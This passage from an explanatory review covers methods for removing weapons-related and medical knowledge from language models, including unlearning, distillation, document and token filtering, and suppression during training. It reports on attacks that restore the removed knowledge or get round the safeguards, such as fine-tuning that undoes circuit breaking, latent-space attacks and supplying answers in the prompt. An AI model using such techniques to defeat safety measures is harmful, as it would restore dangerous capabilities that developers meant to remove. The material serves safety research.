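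These experiments are strong evidence that common unlearning methods leave most of the knowledge in the weights, but there is less evidence about the form it takes. Barez and colleagues support the claim that the underlying mechanisms survive with a single 2023 study, which examined fine-tuning on artificial tasks, not the unlearning of biology. Researchers still disagree about why training on harmless text revives unlearned knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) proposes that syntax is the cause.

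Barez and colleagues raise two further problems that would remain even if unlearning worked perfectly. A model might piece together a dangerous capability from harmless knowledge, such as basic programming. It might also become worse at avoiding dangers it no longer understands, such as security flaws in the code it writes. Both problems also apply to filtered models. The second resembles an effect of toxicity filters, which made models worse at recognising toxic text.

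### Newer methods and their tests

Some newer methods try to make unlearning harder to reverse. One combines it with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains a model towards weights that can change slightly without much effect on its behaviour. Each training step finds the small change to the weights that would best restore the forbidden knowledge, then adjusts the model to withstand it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* reports that one such method matches TAR's resistance with much less compute.

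Tests by other researchers have been less encouraging. Lee and colleagues found that SAM and representation noising, another method designed to resist fine-tuning, both became much less effective under stronger attacks. Lee and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but Deeb and Roger, who were not, got a similar result with a representation-noising model supplied by its developers. Retraining made that model as accurate as the original model after fine-tuning.

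Some papers still emphasise how models score before any tampering. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower WMDP scores than RMU on two models, with slightly better general accuracy. But RMU already scored close to chance before an attack, so a further reduction is weak evidence of durability. Retraining tests are more relevant, and other papers from 2026 include them. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026), which deals with toxic language, describes fine-tuning the unlearned model on ten examples of what it should have forgotten and, separately, on 1,000 examples of what it should have kept. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* uses Deeb and Roger's test and attributes the usual failures to the minor components of a model's representations, which ordinary unlearning neglects. TAR's developers also considered their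 method robust, but an outside comparison showed that the resistant model was of little use. Developers should want a similar outside test of any newer method before they rely on it.

### Distilling an unlearned model into a new one

In the Korean experiment, the model that started from random weights learned the language about as slowly as one that had never seen it. Lee and colleagues turned this into a method. They first unlearn the forget domain from a model in the ordinary, reversible way. They then use that model as the teacher in distillation, training a second model, the student, to reproduce the teacher's predictions.

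For each token, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to all possible next tokens. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

divergence = sum over all possible next tokens of p_teacher × log(p_teacher ÷ p_student)

The student learns good English because the teacher predicts English well. The unlearned teacher's predictions on Korean text contain almost no useful information, so the student learns little Korean. Any Korean still latent in the teacher's weights does not transfer, because the student copies only the teacher's predictions.

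Lee and colleagues distilled students from teachers unlearned by gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains a model to give every possible next token the same probability on text from the forget domain. In every case, the student was harder to retrain than its teacher, and some students came close to a model trained from scratch on filtered data. The student's resistance to retraining depended on how well the teacher had been unlearned. In the arithmetic experiment, which used models with about 300 million parameters, RMU reduced accuracy on multiplication and division to 6.8%, but accuracy on addition and subtraction also fell, from 87.5% to about 62%. With MaxEnt, accuracy was 1.3% on multiplication and division and 80% on addition and subtraction, and the student was more resistant than the one distilled from the RMU teacher.

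The drawback is cost, since these students needed as many training steps as the original models. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version, called UNDO, in which the student starts as a damaged copy of the teacher:

starting weights = (1 − α) × teacher's weights + α × β × random noise

This α is unrelated to the one in RMU. At 0, the student starts as an exact copy of the teacher, and at 1, none of the teacher's weights remain. The noise strength, β, made much less difference. Distillation then repairs the damage by training the student to match the teacher. A higher α made the student harder to retrain but slower to repair. At the strongest setting, UNDO roughly matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the compute.

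The results were weaker in a more realistic test, when Lee and colleagues used UNDO to remove WMDP knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. The model became more resistant to retraining, but its MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the model too little, because they distilled it on text equal to only 0.015% of its original pretraining data. UNDO might do better with more compute. But dangerous biology is much harder to separate from useful biology than Korean is from English, and more compute wouldn't necessarily solve that problem.

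Distillation removes much of unlearning's appeal, because 60% of a pretraining run is still very expensive for a large model. It makes more sense for a developer that already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one, as is common, because unlearning the large model first adds little to the cost. It also requires far less labelling than filtering. Lee and colleagues needed labels for only about 0.01% of the pretraining data to unlearn the teacher, whereas filtering requires classifying all of it. In June 2025, they considered filtering at the necessary scale impractical, but two months later O'Brien and colleagues published models trained on filtered data.

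## The first models trained without weapons-related knowledge, August 2025

In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford posted *Deep Ignorance*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR the following year. They removed text related to biological weapons from a training corpus, trained language models from scratch on the rest, and then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge.

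People had proposed this kind of filtering years earlier. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it went unstudied for so long because few academic or non-profit groups could afford to pretrain models. Companies had the money, but they faced competition, and publishing details of their training data could have exposed them to copyright lawsuits.

### Training the models

Every model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from about 410 million English web documents. For the last 50 billion, O'Brien and colleagues switched to a mixture that was half new web pages, with the rest mostly research papers, Wikipedia articles and collections of questions or instructions with answers. Developers often finish pretraining this way, but this mixture contained more science than usual. The researchers wanted the unfiltered model to know a fair amount of biology,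 because otherwise filtering could have made little difference. They trained only until that model reached 50% on the original WMDP-Bio test, and used the rest of their budget to train filtered versions.

One run took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips, and the contract for all the pretraining cost $476,000. Because a filtered corpus is smaller, the filtered models trained on some documents twice to reach the same 550 billion tokens. The models were otherwise identical in design and training settings, so any large difference in their scores should come from the missing text.

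### A word list followed by a classifier

The filter had to sort hundreds of millions of documents with little compute, so O'Brien and colleagues first screened them against a word list, then ran a classifier only on those containing suspicious terms.

The researchers built the list of terms from the papers on hazard-related biology that accompany WMDP-Bio. They used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to extract technical terms from 15,231 of these papers and then assess each term separately for relevance to biological risk. They dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, leaving 6,178. They flagged any document containing at least two of these terms as suspicious. This takes only a text search, which runs quickly on ordinary processors, and it cleared more than 90% of documents immediately.

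On a labelled test set that included web pages, the list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. Many of the terms are names of particular viruses or laboratory products, but broader ones such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine" help explain the low precision.

The classifier, a small language model named ModernBERT-Large, estimates the probability that a flagged document contains the unwanted knowledge. The researchers trained it on about 198,000 examples. Nearly all the text that experts had already labelled came from scientific papers. The same facts also appear on the web in lecture transcripts and exam questions, so the researchers had another model rewrite papers in those forms. They also had Llama label about 75,000 web pages that the word list had flagged. The classifier reads long documents in pieces, and the whole document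 is removed if any piece scores above the threshold of 1.05%.

O'Brien and colleagues concentrated on two versions of the filter:

| | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|
| Method in the first 500 billion tokens | Word list alone | Word list alone |
| Documents removed there | 8.42% | 8.42% |
| Method in the last 50 billion tokens | Word list alone | Word list, then classifier |
| Documents removed there | 9.36% | 4.96% |

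The "weak" filter still removes every flagged document from the first 91% of the training text. It is more lenient only in the final stage, where it keeps flagged documents that the classifier clears. The researchers replaced the removed documents with flagged documents that the classifier had cleared, so that the training text still contained about as much science.

Filtering took very little compute compared with training. Using both the word list and the classifier throughout would take 0.83% of the compute needed to train the model, and the weak filter took 0.61%. About 70% of the larger figure was for preparing the classifier, mainly having Llama models label and rewrite documents, and a developer could reuse that work. The compute needed for scanning depends on the amount of text, not on the size of the model, so filtering should take an even smaller share for a larger model trained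 on the same text.

### What the filter removed by mistake

O'Brien and colleagues looked at random samples of the documents that the weak filter removed from the final stage. Most were research papers, often on medicine, public health or virology. One reviewed the evidence that infections cause Crohn's disease, and another studied the blood of hepatitis B patients. The filter removed other documents plainly by mistake, including a news report on oil prices that mentioned Covid, a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering.

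Both the word list and the classifier had flagged these documents. The very low threshold probably caused many such errors. The labels may have contributed too, because the researchers had told Llama to count borderline documents as hazardous and to lean toward that label for technical text about Covid. They also suspect that translation exercises confused the classifier, which had been trained only on English.

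The filter's error rate on the actual training corpus is unknown because O'Brien and colleagues would have had to label a large sample to measure it. They acknowledge that the false-positive rate is probably high and that losing so much text might affect a model in ways that standard tests miss. Even so, they were more worried about filters that remove too little, because their models did about as well on general tests as unfiltered ones after the filter removed close to a tenth of the training documents, many of them harmless.

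### What the filtered models knew

Models can use shortcuts on the original WMDP-Bio test, such as always choosing the longest answer, which gets 46% of the questions right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore relied on their two corrected versions, the 868 robust questions and the cloze test. Guessing scores 25% on both.

| | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, robust questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
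| WMDP-Bio, cloze | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.0% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

On the cloze test, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On the robust questions, they kept about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. One possible explanation for the remaining lead is that the filtered models learned enough ordinary biology to rule out some of the wrong options. Another is that the questions still contain clues that the screening missed. Clues certainly mattered on the 405 questions the researchers had discarded, where the strongly filtered model scored 49% and the weakly filtered one 57%. On the full original test, the two models scored 40% and 41%, which is less than someone who knows no biology would score by always picking the longest answer.

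The difference between the two filters is small enough to be chance, since a score on 868 questions can easily vary by a point or two. A model trained with both the word list and the classifier in both stages scored similarly, with 35.3% on the robust questions and 25.7% on the cloze test. This suggests that a developer could keep much of the harmless text that the word list flags with little loss of protection.

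General ability held up well. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter hardly changed it. The weakly filtered model had a higher average score than the unfiltered one, but almost all of that gain came from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The unfiltered model scored 47.1% on LAMBADA in this comparison and 51.9% in another table of the same paper, so the gain may be mostly noise. O'Brien and colleagues claim no apparent damage only for subjects outside biology. A hospital or a vaccine maker would want to know much more about what the models had lost in biology.

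The researchers also compared filtering with circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's activations when the dangerous subject comes up. They applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model with and without latent adversarial training, which disturbs the activations during training to bring out unwanted answers and teaches the model to withstand this. Circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the cloze test. Among attacks that change only the prompt, circuit breaking held up better when the prompt contained 16 other questions with their answers, while filtering did better on average against an automated search for text that raises the model's score.

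Few developers would filter pretraining data if filtering had no other advantage, because they can add circuit breaking to a finished model in far less time.

### Fine-tuning the knowledge back in

The advantage appeared when O'Brien and colleagues changed the models' weights. They fine-tuned each model on two passes through the WMDP papers, a total of 305 million tokens over 10,000 steps. They ran this attack four times per model, twice changing all the weights and twice training only an adapter. A run took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips and used less than 0.06% as many tokens as the original training.

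The circuit-breaking models quickly returned to the unfiltered model's level, as in the earlier tests by Che and colleagues. The filtered models improved, but after all 10,000 steps they still had noticeably less weapons-related knowledge than the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues count a model as resistant if it stays below the unfiltered model's level. This standard is fairly generous, since a model can meet it after regaining much of the missing knowledge.

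In a second experiment, fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology soon undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents could therefore remove circuit breaking by accident. The result also fits the earlier evidence that unlearning leaves the knowledge in place.

A latent-space attack changes a model's activations without changing its weights. O'Brien and colleagues chose changes that produced right answers to 32 practice questions. On multiple-choice questions, the attack worked surprisingly well against the filtered models, and circuit breaking with latent adversarial training resisted it better. On the cloze test, the filtered models did better than the circuit-breaking ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack exploited a general trick for answering multiple-choice questions. That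 seems likely, because uncovering hidden knowledge should have raised the cloze scores as well.

*Deep Ignorance* describes filtering as more than ten times as resistant to fine-tuning attacks as the best methods applied after training. Its own comparison with circuit breaking supports this claim better than its survey of ten earlier papers does. The longest attack in the survey ran for 3,000 steps, but the survey lists how long each team trained, which can be far longer than it took to break the defence. The attacks also used different models, data and batch sizes.

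The choice of fine-tuning text also mattered. The researchers fine-tuned models on 80,000 of the documents they had removed from the final stage, choosing those with the highest classifier scores. After 150 million tokens, the models had learned less from these than from the WMDP papers, especially as measured by the cloze test, perhaps partly because the exam's writers drew their questions from those papers. A developer restoring the knowledge for trusted users may therefore do better with a carefully chosen collection than with the text the filter removed. However, the 80,000 documents were only about 2% of what the weak filter had removed from that stage, and O'Brien and colleagues expect the gap to shrink for anyone who has all of it. They kept the removed text private as a precaution.

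Resistance to fine-tuning may also matter to companies that never release their weights. If a company's own engineers can't bring out a capability by changing the weights, that is much stronger evidence that the model lacks it than a failed search for jailbreaks.

### Putting the answer in the prompt

The filtered models lacked the removed facts but could still read text that contained them. To test how much this mattered, O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write questions about the abstracts of 1,000 WMDP papers, one for each abstract. An expert was meant to be able to answer each question without the abstract, while a non-expert was meant to find it hard without the abstract and trivial with it.

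The filtered model scored close to chance on the closed-book version, which left out the abstract. With the abstract in the prompt, in the open-book version, it did nearly as well as the unfiltered model. The remaining gap may exist because the unfiltered model could combine the abstract with knowledge from pretraining. The open-book test is an idealised version of web search, because the prompt always contains the right passage and nothing misleading.

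O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right document can also read it without a model's help, so the model adds little. This argument is persuasive for a single abstract, but less so for a project that requires finding, understanding and combining dozens of papers, which is work that people increasingly give to AI systems with search tools.

Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models closed much of this gap. The models could no longer reliably answer the biology questions, even when the prompt contained the answer. The combination also resisted latent-space attacks and prompts containing worked examples better than filtering alone. It performed about the same on the other tests and may have been slightly harder to fine-tune.

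None of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with the open-book test. The separate results made this likely, since fine-tuning disables circuit breaking and filtering never stopped the model from using information in the prompt. For an open-weight model, combining filtering with circuit breaking therefore protects mainly against people who can't or don't fine-tune it. The combination looks more useful for a model the developer hosts, because the developer decides whether customers may fine-tune it.

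### Training on false biology

O'Brien and colleagues also trained a filtered model on false information, hoping this would make it harder for an attacker to later fine-tune the model on true information. An earlier, smaller experiment at Anthropic had given them some reason to think this might work.

The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP papers in two ways and mixed the results into the data for the final stage of training. In the subtler version, Claude replaced names, numbers and technical terms with wrong ones that would seem plausible to a non-expert. In the cruder version, it filled the papers with misused school biology terms, following an example in its instructions that described the anthrax bacterium as a "nuclear, cellular, acidic, mitochondrial virus".

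Training on the false papers mostly failed to make models more resistant to attack. These models improved slightly more slowly on multiple-choice questions during fine-tuning, but they did no better against the other attacks and sometimes did worse. Even before any attack, the false papers often raised a filtered model's scores on the biology tests.

The models can hardly have learned accurate facts from text that contained almost none. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the language of biology to exploit clues in the tests. If so, even the corrected tests measure something besides knowledge, and the filtered models' above-chance scores on the robust questions may overstate what they know about weapons-related biology. The researchers also think it was a mistake to rewrite each paper separately, because the rewritten papers contradicted one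 another and gave the model no consistent false picture to learn.

### Anthropic's experiment

On 19 August 2025, Anthropic described a similar experiment in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) covered a wider subject, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and spent much of their effort comparing ways to find information about it.

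The most capable classifier was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with written rules about what counted as harmful. Another, which needed less compute, was a much smaller language model fine-tuned on labelled examples. In a third method, the researchers trained a model on harmful weapons text and counted a document as harmful if that model predicted it much better than an ordinary model did. They also tried fastText, a very fast program that uses only words and pairs of neighbouring words, and a search for the names of particular hazards.

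The researchers had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions to produce the harmless documents, and a version of it without refusal training answered WMDP questions to produce the harmful ones. The prompted Claude model had the best F1 score, 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model at 0.94.

Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over an entire pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues used the small model, alone or together with another method. Adding the list of names brought no consistent benefit. Adding the prompted Claude model as a second step was worse. That combined filter was ineffective, as models trained on its data did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data.

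The classifier with the best test score had therefore made the filter worse. Chen and colleagues think real web documents differ too much from the generated ones, and that labelled examples may capture what makes a document harmful better than a prompt does. Other developers have reason to distrust a classifier's F1 score, especially on generated text, until they have trained at least a small model on the filtered data.

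For the main experiment, the researchers trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the other on data that the small classifier had filtered. They started with a larger pool of documents so that both models could train on the same number of examples after filtering. They then compared scores with the following formula:

relative score = (filtered model's accuracy − 25%) ÷ (unfiltered model's accuracy − 25%)

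A relative score of 1 means filtering changed nothing, and 0 means it reduced the model to guessing. Prose and computer code have no multiple-choice answers, so for these the researchers used perplexity, which rises with loss. They subtracted the ratio of the two models' perplexities from 2. A score of 1 again means no change, and a lower score means a worse model.

### A fall of one third

Chen and colleagues summarise their main result as a 33% reduction in the model's accuracy on harmful questions, relative to guessing. The accuracy itself fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, or by 2.9 percentage points. Since guessing earns 25%, the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above chance to begin with, and 2.9 is a third of 8.7:

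(33.7 − 25) − (30.8 − 25) = 8.7 − 5.8 = 2.9

2.9 ÷ 8.7 = 0.33

The calculation is correct, and subtracting the score for guessing is reasonable, but a reduction of a third can wrongly suggest that the model was knowledgeable before filtering. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, these scores correspond to knowing about 12% of the answers before filtering and 8% after. The percentage is also sensitive to small errors in the scores. Each score has a stated margin of 0.4 points, and if the two scores lay at opposite ends of their margins, the reduction could be as small as 25% or as large as 41%.

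The researchers also chose the classifier's threshold, 0.939, from a range they had tried. Results vary partly by chance from one threshold to the next, so choosing one that did well tends to overstate the result slightly.

At that threshold, filtering caused no significant drop in any test of harmless ability. The tests covered prose, code, mathematics, MMLU as a whole, and MMLU's chemistry and biology questions. The chemistry and biology scores fell first when a filter was too aggressive, as expected for subjects so close to the forget domain. The mathematics results were noisy, with filtering raising scores at some thresholds and lowering them at others.

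Chen and colleagues did not try to fine-tune the missing knowledge back into the model or supply it in a prompt, but recommended both as future work. They also suggested using such filters to remove research papers that describe how an AI system might deceive or sabotage its developers.

### Comparing the two experiments

O'Brien's filter, which brought models down to chance on the cloze test, looks much better than Anthropic's partly because the two studies scored their results differently. The table applies Anthropic's calculation to both studies, using the weak filter for O'Brien and colleagues.

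| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered | Share of the lead over guessing that filtering removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, WMDP | 33.7% | 30.8% | 33% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, all of WMDP-Bio | 52.8% | 41.2% | 42% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, robust questions | 43.0% | 34.0% | 50% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, cloze | 36.3% | 26.8% | 84% |

The last three rows describe the same pair of models, but the result doubles depending on how the questions are asked. Chen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and do not mention removing those that can be guessed from the options. Their 33% is therefore most comparable to the 42% for all of WMDP-Bio, though only roughly, because Anthropic's filter had to cover more kinds of weapon and Anthropic's model had less knowledge to begin with.

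The studies also differ in how much other researchers can check. O'Brien and colleagues released 18 models and their code, so anyone can repeat the attacks or try new ones. Chen and colleagues describe their model only as medium-sized and do not report how much text they removed. Their experiment still provides some independent support, because a different team, at a company that trains leading models, used a different classifier and also found that filtering lowered scores on weapons-related questions and left general ability roughly unchanged.

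O'Brien's word list came from papers that included the sources of the exam questions, and Chen and colleagues tested their classifiers on answers to WMDP questions before using WMDP to test their models. A filter fitted this closely to an exam may lower the exam score more than it lowers knowledge of the wider subject. A company worried about an actual weapon would lack the two teams' advantage, because it would first have to decide which facts matter and would probably have no matching exam to check its filter against.

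Both studies measured knowledge by asking short questions. O'Brien and colleagues tested text-only base models with no assistant training, so they could not observe whether filtering made the models less helpful to someone planning an experiment. The results also provide little evidence about unwanted tendencies, as opposed to knowledge.

Model size is another limitation. Even the unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model was weak by 2025 standards, scoring 43% on the robust questions, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size trained on far more text, scored 65%. A stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from the general biology that the filter leaves in, or learn them faster during fine-tuning. Neither team published results for more than one model size, so their experiments don't show whether filtering becomes more or less effective as models grow.

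## Removing single tokens and suppressing a domain during training, 2026

Both experiments of August 2025 used a single model size and removed whole documents. Early in 2026, Rathi and Radford published results for six model sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They filtered medicine token by token out of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used the same subject and web pages and most of the same test design, but also trained their models against some of the documents they had removed.

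### Why a document is too large a unit

Much medical text appears in documents about other subjects. When Rathi and Radford ran their token classifier over the training data, only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, and 37% were more than one-tenth medical. A developer who can only keep or drop whole documents must either discard a large part of the corpus or leave many medical passages in it. Rathi and Radford's document filter marked 18% of documents as medical, but by the token-level labels only half the tokens in those documents were medical, so removing the documents also removed the harmless text in the other half.

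The scattered passages matter because a model can learn from them. Radford saw this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Its training documents were in English, but some quoted a line or two of French, and the model learned basic French from those lines.

To compare token filtering with document filtering, the researchers trained models with 521 million parameters on data filtered at many thresholds, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At any given loss on medical text, the token-filtered models had a lower loss on biology than the document-filtered ones, so token filtering could reduce medical knowledge by the same amount while preserving more knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject.

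### Masking a token and replacing it

In ordinary training, the model is trained to predict each token and then uses it as context for predicting later tokens. Rathi and Radford tried removing tokens only as prediction targets, which they call loss masking, and removing them as context too.

With loss masking, the training program leaves medical tokens out of the loss:

masked loss = average of −log p(token | earlier tokens), over the non-medical tokens only

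The model never gets an update for predicting a medical token, but the token stays in the input when the model learns to predict the harmless words that follow. In a sentence about a nurse who fits a catheter and then drives home, the word "catheter" is part of the input when the model learns to predict the words about the drive. This keeps the text coherent, but the model can learn something about medical words from their surroundings.

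The second method, removal, also replaces each medical token with a placeholder. This keeps medical tokens out of the model's context but leaves gaps in the text. At the largest model size, removal produced the greatest compute slowdown and the most resistance to fine-tuning.

### Labelling tokens without human labels

Researchers can get labelled documents fairly easily, but no large collection of text had each token marked as medical or not. Rathi and Radford made one with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a language model's activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. Many of these features respond to a recognisable topic.

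The researchers took an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B. Claude 3.5 Haiku described each feature, and Claude Sonnet 4 used the descriptions to classify features as medical or not. After discarding features whose descriptions fitted poorly, the researchers had 600 medical ones left.

A token counted as medical if its activation on at least two of these features passed a threshold of four standard deviations above the average. The researchers required two because a single feature could be misleading or badly described. They then extended the label to any neighbouring token with some positive activation on a medical feature, and repeated this until nothing changed. This way, a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" gets the label, not just "catheter".

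Running a nine-billion-parameter model over an entire pretraining corpus would take too much compute, so the researchers labelled only a sample and used 8.2 million tokens of it, half of them medical, to train a smaller classifier. The classifier needs the words on both sides of a token, since "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term. They built it from two language models of 224 million parameters each, one processing text forwards and the other backwards, and a linear classifier applied to their combined activations.

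On web pages, this classifier had an F1 score of 0.894, compared with 0.812 for a linear classifier on ModernBERT-Large, the model that O'Brien and colleagues had fine-tuned for their document filter. When Rathi and Radford set several classifiers to each remove 20% of tokens, the more accurate ones generally produced models with a better balance of medical ignorance and general ability. Chen and colleagues had found the opposite with their best-scoring classifier, but they had tested it on generated text, while this test used real web pages.

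### The gap widens with model size

Token removal caused the compute slowdown of more than 7,000 times in the 1.8-billion-parameter model, while document filtering caused a slowdown of only about 30 times. Both slowdowns grew with model size because filtering made the loss on medical text fall more slowly as compute increased.

This partly answers the question left open by the single-size experiments, but only for models up to 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the trend might reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses.

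There are two reasons for some caution about the size of the difference between 7,000 and 30. The researchers point out that loss is a somewhat unfair test of loss masking, because masking acts directly on the loss. They also cleaned the medical test text with the same autoencoder labels used to train the token classifier, so the test concentrated on the kind of token the filter was built to remove, an advantage document filtering didn't have.

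Question answering is a fairer comparison. Rathi and Radford trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models on about 122,000 multiple-choice questions to teach them the format, then gave them medical exams. All the filtered models scored near chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the United States medical licensing exam. The token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered one on the American exam and the medical part of MMLU, and about as well on the harmless subjects. So token filtering still worked better, but its advantage was much smaller than in the slowdown figures. In the text, Rathi and Radford report no noticeable harm to the subjects they wanted to keep, although they mention a slight loss in biology in a caption.

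The researchers also trained the models to chat and asked them health questions that people commonly type into search engines. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer was relevant, coherent and correct. According to the paper's text, token filtering made answers four times less relevant and coherent and ten times less correct, but the corresponding chart's caption gives these figures as three times and up to 20 times. Either way, document filtering had a milder effect.

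In the sample answers, the unfiltered model said adults get botulism from contaminated food, while the model trained with loss masking blamed bullying, peer pressure and social media. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained with token removal described a cold as a temperature below 10°C. Both filtered models write fluently but plainly lack medical knowledge. A user who didn't know better might still believe some of their answers.

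### Fine-tuning against RMU

Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, until their loss on other PubMed papers matched the unfiltered model's. The learning rate sets the size of each update, and for each model they picked the one that reached that loss fastest. They ran the same attack on models treated with RMU, which scrambles a trained model's activations on the subject being removed.

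At 1.8 billion parameters, removing documents before pretraining required 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens as RMU, loss masking three times as many, and token removal 13 times as many. The paper's introduction rounds filtering's advantage over RMU to ten times, which is fair for token removal but far too high for document filtering, at least on this test.

Before the attack, the RMU model looked the safest. Its loss on medical text was 10.73, about three times that of the token-removal model. Nearly all of this advantage disappeared within a couple of updates, while the filtered models improved gradually.

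As the models grew, each method became easier to undo relative to the amount of pretraining. RMU deteriorated fastest, so its disadvantage against filtering increased with size. The compute slowdown from filtering also rose with size, leaving larger filtered models further behind their unfiltered counterparts, but an attacker could close that gap with a smaller fraction of the original training.

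### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

Filtering toxic text had made models worse at recognising it, which suggested that a model ignorant of medicine might be hard to control on medical questions. A developer would presumably want the model to decline such questions instead of answering with warnings about peer pressure and botulism.

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their chat models to refuse medical questions in one sentence and answer ordinary requests normally, then tested them on new examples of both. The token-removal model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The loss-masking model refused slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical questions.

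The researchers attribute this to whether the model has seen a domain's tokens in training. A model that has never trained on medical words can learn to refuse medical questions by noticing unfamiliar words, without understanding medicine. Toxic language lacks this clue because most of it combines words that a model trained on polite text has already seen, though not used as insults.

To check this, they tested whether small models could tell research papers on neurology from papers on infectious disease. Models trained with token filtering separated medical from non-medical text about as well as an unfiltered model, but were much worse at telling the two medical subjects apart. This would be expected if the filtered models had learned little more than to recognize medical text as unfamiliar. The weaker result for loss masking also fits this explanation, since that model had still read medical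 words as context.

This would make it hard for a developer to teach such a model to discuss neurology but refuse questions about infectious disease. A model that refuses whatever looks unfamiliar might also refuse harmless questions on obscure subjects. The experiment would not reveal this, because its ordinary requests were general instructions. Since no model can refuse more than all the questions, "twice as often" also means that the unfiltered model refused at most about half of them, so the token-removal model was compared with a rather weak baseline.

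### The cost of wrong labels

Even the best token classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. To find out how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford deliberately reversed some of its decisions at random and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the results. If the classifier's accuracy is *a* and the share of reversed decisions is *r*, the new error rate is:

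error rate = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

For a classifier with an accuracy of 0.89, reversing one decision in ten raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. The compute slowdown fell sharply with the first few added errors and then levelled off. A developer with a good classifier therefore loses much more from a small drop in accuracy than one whose classifier is already poor.

A stricter threshold can compensate for a bad classifier. It removes nearly all the medical text and much of the harmless text, but a large enough model can learn the other subjects from the harmless text that remains. In the experiments, as models trained with stricter filtering grew, they moved towards high loss on medical text and low loss elsewhere. Stricter filtering also made models worse at everything for a given amount of training, so compensating for a bad classifier this way takes extra compute.

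The labels can be fairly rough. Rathi and Radford had Claude label whole sentences or documents and gave every token inside the same label. The resulting token classifiers were only slightly worse, though the gap grew with scale. Rathi and Radford also trained a strong classifier on labels from a weak one. The strong classifier outperformed the weak one with token labels but did worse than it with document labels. Rough labels would help in a subject where no autoencoder has suitable features.

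A better threshold doesn't remove the need for labels from models that know far more than the model being trained, and a company building the most capable model in the world has no better one to label its data. Another problem is that the classifier identifies tokens about medicine, which may not be the same as the tokens that make a model good at medicine. For example, a passage on statistics could help a model read clinical trials and still pass the filter.

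Filtering was roughly ten times less effective when it began only after 40% of training. This is a good reason for developers not to save money by filtering only the last stage of pretraining.

### Training against the removed documents

Filtering removes medical text from the training data, but the model still learns about medicine from the text that remains. Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, uses the removed documents to counter this learning. It interrupts normal pretraining with occasional steps of gradient ascent on the medical text.

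The researchers first used a classifier to rank FineWeb-Edu documents by how medical they were, then removed the highest-ranked ones, which made up 20% of all tokens. For suppression they used only the top 5%. The wider cut caught 99% of medical documents in a test sample, but fewer than half of the documents it removed were medical. In the narrower set, 94% were medical. The narrower set has to be cleaner because the model misses what it could have learned from any non-medical document there and is also trained to predict that document badly.

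After every 50 ordinary updates, the training program makes one suppression update:

new weights = Update(θ, ∇L_F(θ); c × η)

L_F(θ) = −(next-token loss on the medical documents)

θ is the current weights, and ∇L_F is the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise L_F fastest. Update is the optimizer, the rule that turns a gradient into a change to the weights. It lowers whatever loss it is given, and lowering L_F raises the real loss on medical text. η is the ordinary learning rate at that point in training, and c makes the suppression step larger. Glarou and Jaggi set c to 5 for most models and 3 for the largest. Pretraining then continues from the new weights on harmless text, which repairs much of the general damage.

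The largest model, with 1.03 billion parameters, receives roughly 63,000 ordinary updates and 1,260 suppression updates. Suppression adds about 2% to the compute and increases the memory needed for the weights and optimizer state by a third to a half.

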